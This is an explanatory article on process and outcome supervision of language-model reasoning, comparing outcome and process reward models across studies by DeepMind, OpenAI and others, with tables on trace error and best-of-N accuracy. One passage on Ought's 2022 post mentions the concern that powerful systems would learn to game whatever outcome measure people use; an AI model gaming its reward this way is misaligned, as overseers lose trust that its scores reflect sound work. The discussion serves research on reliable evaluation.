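# Process Supervision and Outcome Supervision of Reasoning, and Why Evaluations That Mix Them Are Hard to Interpret

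## Grading answers and grading steps

Large language models usually solve a hard problem by writing out a series of intermediate steps and then an answer. This text, including the answer, is called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. *Outcome supervision* is feedback that depends only on whether the final answer is right, while *process supervision* is feedback on the individual steps. Developers use both to train models, and researchers use the same two kinds of judgement to measure how well the training worked. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can often check an answer instantly but checking a step generally requires a reader.

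Grading the answer and grading the steps can give different results for the same solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model first multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, the correct answer.

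Twelve is correct, so a grader who checks only the answer gives full marks. A grader who checks the steps passes the first step and fails the second, since a day does not contain two days. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that has to be undone to reach the correct solution. Every step before that one counts as correct, and every step from it onwards counts as incorrect, including the final line, "12".

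The model may have reasoned correctly and garbled the English, since all the arithmetic is right. The garbling would make the solution hard for a pupil to learn from, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only needs the number. Uesato and colleagues chose the example because it was bad (they call it "lemon-picked"), so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It is consistent with how the model was trained, though. Training kept the model's own solutions that ended in the right answer, regardless of whether the sentences leading up to it were true.

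### Where the terms came from

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, set out the distinction in an April 2022 post titled *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They described a spectrum of machine learning systems, from process-based systems, which break a task down in a way people can understand and have their reasoning steps supervised directly, to outcome-based systems, which are optimised end to end with supervision of the final result. One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not watched many similar telescopes unfold, but they expected this one to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun claimed little originality and gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Part of their motive was safety, as they worried that powerful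 systems would learn to game whatever measure of outcomes people used.

Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, in what they believed was the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using MATH, a harder set of problems. By then the terms had narrowed. Ought's spectrum concerned how people build a whole system, whereas *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the Lightman results, defines process supervision as rewarding each correct step and outcome supervision as rewarding the correct final answer. Most later experiments use the narrower sense.

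A model can write out its steps without being trained by process supervision. Every method that Uesato and colleagues compared produced written steps, including the most outcome-based one, and they warn against equating the two. The training algorithm doesn't determine the type of supervision either. If a developer collects a model's solutions, discards those with wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the rest, the model learns from the full text of the steps, but only the answers have been judged. Uesato and colleagues class imitation of human-written solutions, by contrast, as process-based, because people chose the steps themselves. They also note that a person who marks individual steps may judge them by where they led, in which case the labels look like process supervision but reflect outcomes.

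### Turning a judgement into a score

The model that writes the solutions is the *policy*. The simplest outcome feedback for a policy comes from a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. For a solution *y*, the reward is

*r*(*y*) = 1 if the final answer of *y* matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

Tyrion's answer of 12 earns a reward of 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, observes that the designer has already made a choice by using the formula. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, and Tyrion's garbled solution should have earned 0.

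The formula needs an answer key, which usually doesn't exist outside a benchmark. Researchers therefore train *reward models* to estimate how good a solution is without one. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from labels on whole solutions, usually "right answer" or "wrong answer". Uesato and colleagues applied each solution's label to all of its steps, so their ORM estimated, at each point, the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps. In the DeepMind version, each label records whether everything up to that point is correct. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and trained their PRM to predict those marks.

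Lightman and colleagues deliberately limited how much more information a PRM gets from a solution than an ORM does, by using step labels only up to the first mistake. For a fully correct solution, both kinds of label then indicate that every step is correct. For an incorrect solution, both indicate that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. This comparison assumes that the outcome label accurately reflects the steps. That assumption fails for the face-mask solution, because a label based on the answer marks the solution as correct despite the mistake in its steps.

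A PRM produces one number per step, and comparing whole solutions takes one number per solution. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the estimated probabilities that steps 1 to *n* are correct, two common choices are

product score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

minimum score = the smallest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ.

Lightman and colleagues interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. The minimum is a judgement of the weakest step. They can rank the same two solutions differently, as these invented scores show:

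| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.567 | 0.70 |
| Solution B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.80 |

The product favours A and the minimum favours B. The product also penalises long solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60 and twenty have a product of about 0.36, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases. Lightman and colleagues used the product, though the choice made little difference. They solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

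Those percentages come from *best-of-N*, the usual way to test a reward model. The policy writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the researchers check the final answer of the highest-scoring one. Suppose the policy writes two solutions to the face-mask problem, the garbled one and a clean one, both ending in 12. A good PRM gives the clean solution a much higher score, while a poor reward model might pick the garbled one. Either choice counts as a success, because best-of-N checks only the final answer.

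### Four kinds of solution

An answer is right or wrong, and the steps are sound or contain at least one error, which makes four cells. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, provide real counts. They had three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. The 237 solutions fall out as follows:

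| | Steps sound | At least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 130 | 24 |
| **Answer wrong** | 0 | 83 |

Final-answer accuracy is the top row's share of all solutions, (130 + 24) / 237, or 65%. *Final-answer error* is the remaining 35%. Strictly, it is a share of problems, but here each problem is counted three times, once per model. *Trace error* is the share of right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step, 24 / (130 + 24), or 15.6%, so it leaves out the bottom row. Uesato and colleagues defined it this way because a program that can check answers can filter out the wrong ones, but nobody will catch the flawed solutions that pass the filter.

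Because trace error is measured only over solutions that reach the right answer, it can rise even when no more solutions contain a faulty step. If further training moved 50 of the 83 wrong-answer solutions into the top right cell, where the answer is right but a step is faulty, accuracy would rise from 65% to 86% and trace error from 15.6% to 36%. The number of solutions with a faulty step would still be 107, but someone who saw only the trace error would conclude that the reasoning had deteriorated. When two models differ greatly in accuracy, a comparison of their trace error therefore partly reflects which problems each model answered correctly.

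Real models can get worse on the steps while they improve on the answers. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions to medical exam questions. Its accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of its steps that an AI judge marked as factually wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. This share is calculated over all steps, in right and wrong answers alike, so it is not trace error as defined above, and the change of denominator could in principle distort it less. On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the share still rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%. The exact percentages depend on the judge, but several judges found an increase, and a clinical expert who marked 150 steps without knowing their origin found the same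 ordering.

The zero in the bottom left cell is somewhat suspect. If the final answer counts as a step, as it does for Uesato and colleagues, then a wrong answer is a wrong step and the cell is empty by definition. In practice, grading errors can still put solutions there. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. The key may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely, and corrected or dropped them before grading. Finally, the step check may be incomplete. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) use a program that checks whether each step draws on the right quantities but not which operation combines them, so a solution that adds where it should multiply can pass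 and still end in a wrong answer.

Outcome and process judgements conflict in the top right cell, where the answer is right but a step is wrong. In eight of the 24 such cases that Yeadon and colleagues sorted, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven were false side remarks, and another seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the requested answer. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one of these, a question about a violin's bridge mute, the model argued that a resonance frequency falls because an amplitude falls, when it actually falls because of the added mass. A trace error of 15.6% therefore overestimates the share of right answers that were luck. On this evidence that share is closer to one in eighty, though two cases are far too few to support a rate.

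The share of right answers that contain wrong steps also depends on difficulty. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of annotated solutions by models of its time, has a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on olympiad problems and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, its hardest set. Puduppully and colleagues found the same trend in a much more controlled setting. They trained very small models only on valid solutions to synthetic word problems, where a program can check every step. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of right answers on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, and for 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. The gap between ProcessBench's 51.8% and the frontier models' 15.6% on hard physics is not a clean measure of progress, because the two projects covered different subjects and had different rules for what counts as an error.

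Rules matter in grading steps because graders disagree about steps far more than about answers. Yeadon and colleagues labelled many of their solutions twice, once with physicists and once with a structured debate between AI models. The two sets of labels agreed on the final answer 95.6% of the time and on whether the solution contained any error 79.3% of the time. When both sets marked a first wrong step, it was the same step in 51.4% of cases. Outcome measures are appealing partly because they are cheaper and less noisy.

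### Four places where a judgement enters a study

So far, we have discussed using judgements as training labels and as measures of success. An experiment can also use them in two other ways, and in all four cases the judgement can be of the answer or of the steps.

| Place | Judging answers | Judging steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training label | The model learns from "right answer" or "wrong answer" | The model learns from a mark on each step |
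| Choice of data | Researchers select solutions or problems by final answer | Researchers select solutions by the quality of their steps |
| Prompt or procedure | A grader receives the true answer, or a retry loop stops once the answer is right | The instructions tell a model to check every step |
| Metric | Share of problems with a right final answer | Share of solutions, or of steps, with an error |

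Studies often mix the columns. The large PRM of Lightman and colleagues is the standard example of process supervision, and it was trained on human labels for individual steps. But the researchers used final answers to help choose which solutions to label. They preferred "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current PRM rated highly but which failed the answer check, because they reasoned that the PRM would learn little from obvious errors. In the phase that supplied about 95% of the labels, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer. The labellers could also see the correct final answer while they marked the steps. The researchers then evaluated the PRM by best-of-N, graded by final answer. OpenAI acknowledges this last point in its own summary, which reports better performance "even when judged by outcomes".

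None of this is a mistake, and Uesato and colleagues did similar things. They collected step labels only on problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong, showed annotators a reference solution, and used final-answer error to choose among successive versions of a model during reinforcement learning. They did report both metrics, which required a new round of human marking for each model they tested.

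A model can also be trained on outcomes and evaluated on process. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes a verdict on each step of a solution and then a verdict on the whole. Its reward depends only on whether the overall verdict is right, but it is tested on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates wrong steps. Whether to call the result process supervision is partly a matter of taste. The same judgement can also play different roles in successive rounds of training. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) depicts a loop in which step data train a PRM and the use of the PRM produces the next round of data, so a judgement that serves as a training label in one round becomes a rule for choosing data in the next.

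When the places use different kinds of judgement, a reader can't tell which place caused a change in the score. Suppose a team trains a PRM on step labels, following the recipe above, and its best-of-N accuracy is five points higher than an ORM's. The gain may come from the step labels, from the selection of convincing wrong-answer solutions (which might also have helped an ORM), or from the labellers' knowledge of the true answer. Two kinds of judgement at four places make sixteen possible designs, and comparing two of them isolates the effect of the training label only if the other three places match.

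An unchanged score is just as hard to interpret. If an intervention had corrected every faulty step in the 24 physics solutions with right answers and changed nothing else, trace error would have fallen from 15.6% to zero. Final-answer accuracy would have stayed at 65%, so a team that measured only answers would have reported that the intervention had no effect.

Lightman and colleagues state that the training sets of their large ORM and large PRM are not directly comparable. For a fairer test, they trained a series of smaller reward models on identical solutions, changing only the kind of label.

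## Experiments that train reward models on answers or on steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on answers and feedback on steps led to about the same final-answer error. About six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for feedback on steps. The results seem to disagree partly because DeepMind mainly compared ways of training a policy, whereas OpenAI kept the policy fixed and compared reward models.

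### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Every model in the DeepMind experiment started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The most process-based policy imitated the human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,118 training problems. The most outcome-based policy had only five of those solutions, as examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on the ones with the right answer. The team ran five rounds of this procedure, a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration, and used the best round.

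For each of the 1,319 test problems, a model again wrote 96 solutions, and the team needed a rule for choosing one. *Majority voting* takes the most common final answer. *Reranking* adds up a reward model's scores for all solutions that share a final answer, takes the answer with the largest total, and returns the highest-scoring solution that reached it. This is a weighted vote, so the result depends less on the reward model than it does in best-of-N.

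| How the policy learned | How the team chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error | Range between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation, then right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
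| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| ORM scores only | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

Two raters marked 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. The low end of each range is the share of solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end is the share in which at least one did. The trace error is the average of the two.

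The top two rows show the main result. Learning from right answers alone gave almost the same final-answer error as imitating people, and it needed only one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) of human labelling per question, where imitation needed hundreds. But the answer-trained policy made far more mistakes on the way to its right answers. The ranges for these mistakes overlap, though the answer-trained policy's range is higher at both ends.

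The two policies used the same base model, number of samples and voting rule. They differed in the type of feedback, but also in the training procedure and in whether people or the model itself wrote the solutions they learned from. The third row is a tighter comparison, because the team added answer-based training to a policy that had already imitated people. Final-answer error fell by about two points. Trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which Uesato and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. So rewarding right answers did little measurable harm to a model that had already learned from human steps. Much of the gap between 11.4% and 19.8% may come from the missing human examples rather than from answer rewards.

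The closest test of the two kinds of reward model uses the same imitation policy with an ORM and with a PRM. With the PRM, final-answer error is 0.7 points lower, or about nine test problems, and trace error is lower by about two solutions out of 200. But this comparison measures what a small amount of step supervision adds to a large amount of outcome supervision, not how step labels compare with answer labels, because the PRM started from the ORM's parameters. The ORM had learned from 96 solutions to each training problem, roughly 680,000 in all. The PRM then learned from a further 1,560 solutions with 9,856 human step labels, at a low learning rate.

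Sharing a starting point could matter quite a lot, since the two kinds of label seem to complement each other. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that one reward model's average best-of-N accuracy, over solutions from six policies, rose from 72.1% to 73.4% when its training also included outcome labels. Some of the success of a PRM that begins as an ORM may therefore come from its earlier training on outcome labels.

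The step labels also reflected some outcome information, because annotators had reference solutions and the labels covered only the 530 problems that the majority vote got wrong. This choice concentrated the labelling budget on hard cases, which makes sense for training a good PRM, but the ORM was not given similarly concentrated data.

Measuring trace error was also harder than collecting training labels. On the training data, annotators agreed about the first incorrect step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On the right-answer solutions used for evaluation, raters agreed 87% of the time about whether a solution was flawless, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions are fine, so two raters who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Uesato and colleagues think that solutions with wrong answers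 tend to contain one clear mistake, whereas mistakes in right-answer solutions are subtler. In one of the five trace errors they print, the annotator objected to a blank line before the final answer, and the researchers would have accepted the solution.

The team ran two more tests. In one, the model could abstain on the 30% of questions where the reward model was least confident. This cut the imitation policy's final-answer error about fivefold (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM), but cut the answer-trained policy's error only threefold. Perhaps a reward model can judge its own confidence better when the steps it reads are sound, though the team did not show this. The other test used pre-algebra problems from MATH, which none of the models had trained on. Final-answer error was between 63% and 68% under every type of supervision.

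### An answer-trained reward model that tracked steps

Uesato and colleagues changed the training signal for the policy that had never been trained to imitate human solutions. Instead of keeping every solution with a right answer, they kept the one solution in 96 that an ORM scored highest. Surprisingly, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the ORM had learned only from answers.

They attribute this to the ORM having learned to judge steps. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels, which it was trained to predict, 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and checking it.

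Part of this has a more ordinary explanation. Suppose a five-step solution has its first mistake in step four and ends in a wrong answer. The outcome label marks all five steps as incorrect because the answer is wrong, while the step labels mark steps one to three as correct. Nothing in those three steps indicates that a mistake will follow, so a reward model given only those steps will probably score them as correct. Its scores then agree with the step labels and disagree with the outcome labels it was trained on. Any reasonable ORM would show some of this pattern, especially on problems where the policy often fails.

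In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues get around this difficulty by repeating the comparison on the last step alone, where the reward model has the whole solution as input. The two labels can then differ only if the answer is right and an earlier step is wrong. The ORM's predictions still agreed more with the step labels. This suggests that the ORM had learned something about steps, though the evidence is limited because the difference can come only from those of the 162 solutions that have a right answer and a wrong earlier step. The researchers warn that the result may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

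The fall in trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% is less secure than it looks, partly because changing the training signal also made the selection stricter, with the best solution in 96 replacing all the solutions with right answers. The result also depends on how the raters' objections are counted. If one rater's objection is enough, the share of flawed solutions fell from 22.8% to 8.4%, but if both raters must object, it rose from 2.1% to 2.6%. The gain therefore consists entirely of flaws that only one rater saw. Some of these may be real errors that are easy to miss, and others may be clumsy sentences like the ones about Tyrion's face masks. ORM training clearly produced steps that people objected to less often, but it is harder to say whether it produced valid steps more often.

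The results in the last two rows of the table, where an ORM or a PRM supplied the rewards after imitation, are again nearly equal. The procedures also differed, since the ORM selected among complete solutions while the PRM selected among 96 candidates for each next step.

### OpenAI's comparison at full scale

Lightman and colleagues removed one source of confusion by using the same policy throughout, so that only the reward model choosing among its solutions changed. They fine-tuned their large reward models from the base version of GPT-4.

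The PRM was trained on PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with the paper. It holds about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The main results treat neutral steps as correct. The labellers saw the correct final answer, to help them catch their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one route.

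When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the PRM picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over the ORM was 29 problems, and it widened as the number of solutions grew. The PRM also did better on more than 200 recent questions from advanced school exams and mathematics competitions.

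These figures compare two recipes that differ in several ways besides the label:

| | PRM | ORM |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the solutions | People who knew the answer | A program that checked the answer |
| Solutions in training | About 75,000 | 100 per problem, over a million |
| How the team chose them | Mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers | At random |
| Share with a right answer | 14.2% | Whatever the policy produced |

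The two reward models' training sets had no solutions in common. Lightman and colleagues considered training the ORM on the PRM's solutions, but so few of those had right answers that the sample would have been badly skewed. Adding random solutions to balance it did not improve the ORM. They therefore gave each reward model the best data they could find for it. This is a reasonable way to compare the two training recipes, but it cannot show how much of the 5.8-point gap comes from judging steps.

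Choosing convincing wrong-answer solutions to label is a form of *active learning*, in which a model helps decide which examples are worth labelling. Lightman and colleagues tested this with smaller models. They trained a selector on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. In each new training set, 80% of the solutions were the selector's highest-rated wrong-answer solutions, and the other 20% were the highest-rated of those that remained. From the slopes of the resulting curves, they estimated that active learning made each labelled solution as useful as about 2.6 randomly chosen ones.

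If that figure also held for the large models, the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would be as useful as about 195,000 random ones, which is far fewer than the ORM had. Active learning therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the estimate comes from PRMs, and the effect of similarly careful selection on an ORM is unknown.

### Three sets of labels for the same solutions

Human step labels were too expensive to collect again under controlled conditions, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of the labellers. They took a smaller base model, pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4, and sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small policy. They labelled every solution in three ways and trained a separate series of small reward models on each set of labels.

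For step labels, the large PRM read the solution, and any step to which it gave more than a 20% chance of being wrong counted as incorrect. The threshold is low because the large PRM was a little too generous. The labels stopped at the first incorrect step, as they had for the human labellers. The second set reduced the same judgements to one label per solution, "correct" if every step passed and "incorrect" otherwise. The third set came from checking the final answer. Here is how the three would treat two solutions, assuming that the large PRM spots the mistakes:

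| Source of the labels | Tyrion's garbled masks (wrong second step, right answer) | Five steps with a mistake in step four, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large PRM, step by step | Correct, incorrect | Correct, correct, correct, incorrect |
| Large PRM, whole solution | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Answer check | Correct | Incorrect |

The top two rows use the same judge, solutions and overall verdicts. They differ only in whether the small reward model's training labels show where the first mistake is. The bottom two rows both give one label per solution, but the answer check approves solutions that reach the right answer through bad steps.

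Reward models trained on step labels were the best at picking from 500 solutions, at every training set size. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next, clearly ahead of those trained by answer checking. Knowing where the mistake is therefore helps, and so does not giving credit for right answers with faulty reasoning. This is the best evidence in either paper that step labels themselves make a reward model better at finding right answers.

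Whether both outcome baselines count as outcome supervision depends on the definition. Under a strict one, labels that come from reading the steps do not count, because they depend on more than the answer. Lightman and colleagues nonetheless consider them the more relevant baseline. They argue that MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, and that the large PRM's labels better represent fields where such cases are rare. The answer check fits the strict definition, and step labels have a larger advantage over it, but that advantage mixes two causes.

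Using a model as the judge also carried some of the earlier mixing into the controlled experiment. The large PRM was trained on labels from people who knew the correct answers, and the solutions they labelled were selected mostly for having wrong answers. Its biases passed to the small models, and a small PRM received many more of its labels per solution than a small ORM did. The comparison shows that step labels from this judge worked better than whole-solution labels from the same judge. Labels from a person who does not know the answer might be noisier, and the advantage of step labels might shrink.

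Success again meant a right final answer. An answer-trained ORM learns to predict exactly this, so the PRM's win is more convincing evidence that it is better at finding right answers. The result doesn't show whether the solutions the PRM picked had better steps because, unlike in DeepMind's study, nobody marked the steps of the chosen solutions.

### Whether the two papers conflict

Lightman and colleagues attribute the different findings to the amount of step supervision. In their small-scale curves, a little step supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and more step supervision does better. OpenAI had step labels on about 48 times as many solutions as DeepMind, which had them on 1,560.

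This fits DeepMind's near tie between the ORM and the PRM, although the PRM there had a little step supervision and a lot of outcome supervision. Such a combination should give only a small advantage. The weighted vote may have reduced the difference further, because it depends on how many solutions reach an answer as well as on their scores.

DeepMind's better-known result, the comparison of 22.3% with 23.5%, involves no reward model, so more step labels for a PRM would not have changed it. The process-supervised side had a full human solution for every training problem. The two papers can both be right here, since imitating good steps is a different intervention from using step labels to pick among solutions.

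The near tie might also be because GSM8K is much easier than MATH. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* by training an ORM and a PRM from the same base models on PRM800K. The PRM was better at choosing among 16 solutions on both GSM8K and MATH. So a PRM with plenty of step labels can outperform an ORM on easy problems too, which supports the explanation by scale. However, they trained the ORM on the skewed selection of solutions that Lightman and colleagues had considered unsuitable for an ORM, and their smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. Some of the PRM's lead may therefore come from the ORM's unsuitable training data.

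Later models also show that a large supply of step labels doesn't guarantee that a PRM will outperform an outcome-based reward model. The Qwen team published both an outcome-based reward model and a PRM with 72 billion parameters. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the two performed almost equally when choosing among eight solutions, averaging 68.9% for the outcome model and 69.3% for the PRM over seven test sets. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) tested the same pair on MATH with up to 128 solutions. The outcome model led by 1.4 points with two solutions and by 6.4 points with 128 (70.0% against 63.6%), whereas in OpenAI's results the PRM's lead grew with more solutions. Because the Qwen models are finished products with different training data, comparing them reveals little about the effect of the labels alone, but the result is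 evidence against a general rule that the PRM's advantage grows with the number of solutions.

### Tool use

Outside mathematics, steps are often actions. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) built *ToolComp*, a benchmark of 485 questions that a model can answer only by chaining tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. At each step the model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result. The team also trained an ORM and a PRM, both from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to choose among 30 attempts at each question.

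On attempts by the base Llama model, the PRM found a right answer 42.65% of the time, against 23.89% for the ORM. On attempts by a fine-tuned version, it found one 60.25% of the time, about 11 points more than the ORM. Its lead was largest on questions that needed nine to twelve steps.

However, the result depends heavily on how Nath and colleagues turned step scores into one score:

| Score for the whole attempt | Accuracy of the PRM's choice |
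|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

The same PRM would have scored about 25 points below the ORM with the product or the minimum, the two rules that Lightman and colleagues considered. Nath and colleagues explain that the minimum and the average penalise an attempt for any wrong step, even if the model recovers. An agent that makes a poor search, notices and tries again can still succeed. The highest step score ignores such mistakes, and it tends to come from a late step. Using a PRM this way is fairly close to judging the outcome, because it rewards an attempt for one very promising step, often near the end, rather than for being sound at every step.

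The PRM also had more chances to do well. Nath and colleagues tried four versions of its step labels and reported the best one. On the benchmark itself, the four versions scored between 45.70% and 60.25%. The worst would have trailed the ORM, and the next-worst, at 49.48%, would have roughly tied with it. They tuned the learning rates of both reward models on separate data, but they didn't try a comparable range of designs for the ORM.

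To make training data, a small Llama model attempted each task, and GPT-4o reviewed each step and rewrote the ones it considered wrong. The ORM's "good" example was the corrected attempt, and its "bad" example was the original. An original attempt therefore counted as bad because GPT-4o had edited it at least once, whether or not its answer was wrong, so the ORM did not learn from outcome labels in the ordinary sense either. The PRM learned from pairs of steps, the original and the rewrite. Both reward models could have learned to score GPT-4o's style higher, which would not help in the test, where Llama wrote everything.

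*ToolComp* shows that step judgements can be very useful for choosing among tool-using attempts. It doesn't show that answer labels would have done worse, because it trained no reward models on them. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) comes closer to making that comparison, in data analysis, though it used rewards to train the policy rather than to choose among its attempts. A model that received step rewards during reinforcement learning reached 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and beat a model that received only outcome rewards.

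### Fourteen subjects

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* argues that ORMs generalise better because outcome labels do not depend on the task and transfer easily. Lee and colleagues ran the broadest test of this claim, extending their experiments from mathematics to MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and history.

One experiment compared four reward models that shared a base model, which made the comparison better controlled than most. Two were *discriminative*, meaning they read a solution and output a number. The other two were *generative*, meaning they wrote a critique before giving a verdict. In each pair, one model learned from outcomes and the other from steps.

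In mathematics, the discriminative PRM did better than the discriminative ORM, as in Lightman and colleagues' work. Across the 14 subjects, the two were about level, the generative PRM did worse than the other models, and the generative ORM did best overall. The same order held with other base models, and the generative ORM also did best on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat the generative PRM on solutions from one policy and roughly matched it on solutions from another. However, it was slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005 for the discriminative models.

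One of several explanations Lee and colleagues offer is that PRMs fail to recognise when a solution recovers from a mistake. Solutions with a wrong step but the right final answer made up 15.3% of the annotated mathematics solutions they examined. PRMs were especially bad at approving these, and larger PRMs were worse than smaller ones. PRMs are trained without labels for the steps after the first mistake, so they never learn that a later step can repair it.

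Some of these solutions surely are recoveries, but others may be flawed arguments that reached the right answer by luck. A PRM that rejects a flawed argument is working as intended, but it loses a point here because the test checks only the final answer. The more often right answers follow wrong steps, the more a final-answer test will favour an ORM. Multiple-choice questions probably make this worse, since one guess in ten is right. However, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs were not just memorising answers.

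Length is another explanation. Suppose that a PRM's score is the product of its step scores, and that the logarithm of each step score is off by an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ². For a solution with *T* steps, the errors add up, and

expected squared error of the log score = *T* × σ².

If σ is 0.1, the score is typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for a four-step solution and about 2.7 for a hundred-step solution. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that the squared error grows at least in proportion to length even if the errors are correlated to a limited extent. For an ORM, which makes a single judgement, they derive a bound that does not depend on length. That bound depends on an assumption about the variance of the ORM's error, and in practice long solutions may be harder for an ORM to judge too.

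The data only partly support this. PRMs lost more accuracy than ORMs as solutions got longer. But across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average length and the reward model's improvement over majority voting was −0.608 for the generative PRM and only −0.058 for the discriminative one. With so few subjects, the discriminative PRM's correlation is indistinguishable from zero, and so are the positive correlations for the two ORMs (0.316 and 0.399).

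*ToolComp* found the opposite pattern, with the PRM's lead growing on longer tasks. The scoring rules may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used the lowest step score, and reported that the average, the product and the last step's score gave similar results. Their PRMs had learned to treat every step after a mistake as wrong, so the last score would tend to be low whenever an earlier one was. The *ToolComp* PRM had learned to judge each step after a history in which GPT-4o had corrected any errors. It may therefore have been more likely to give a high score to a good step that followed a bad one, and *ToolComp* could benefit from this because it used the highest step score.

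The remaining explanation is the quality of the labels. In mathematics, people labeled the steps. For the 14 subjects, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled them, while the outcome labels still came from an answer key and were nearly perfect. The PRMs were therefore trained on less reliable labels than the ORMs. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM deteriorated quickly.

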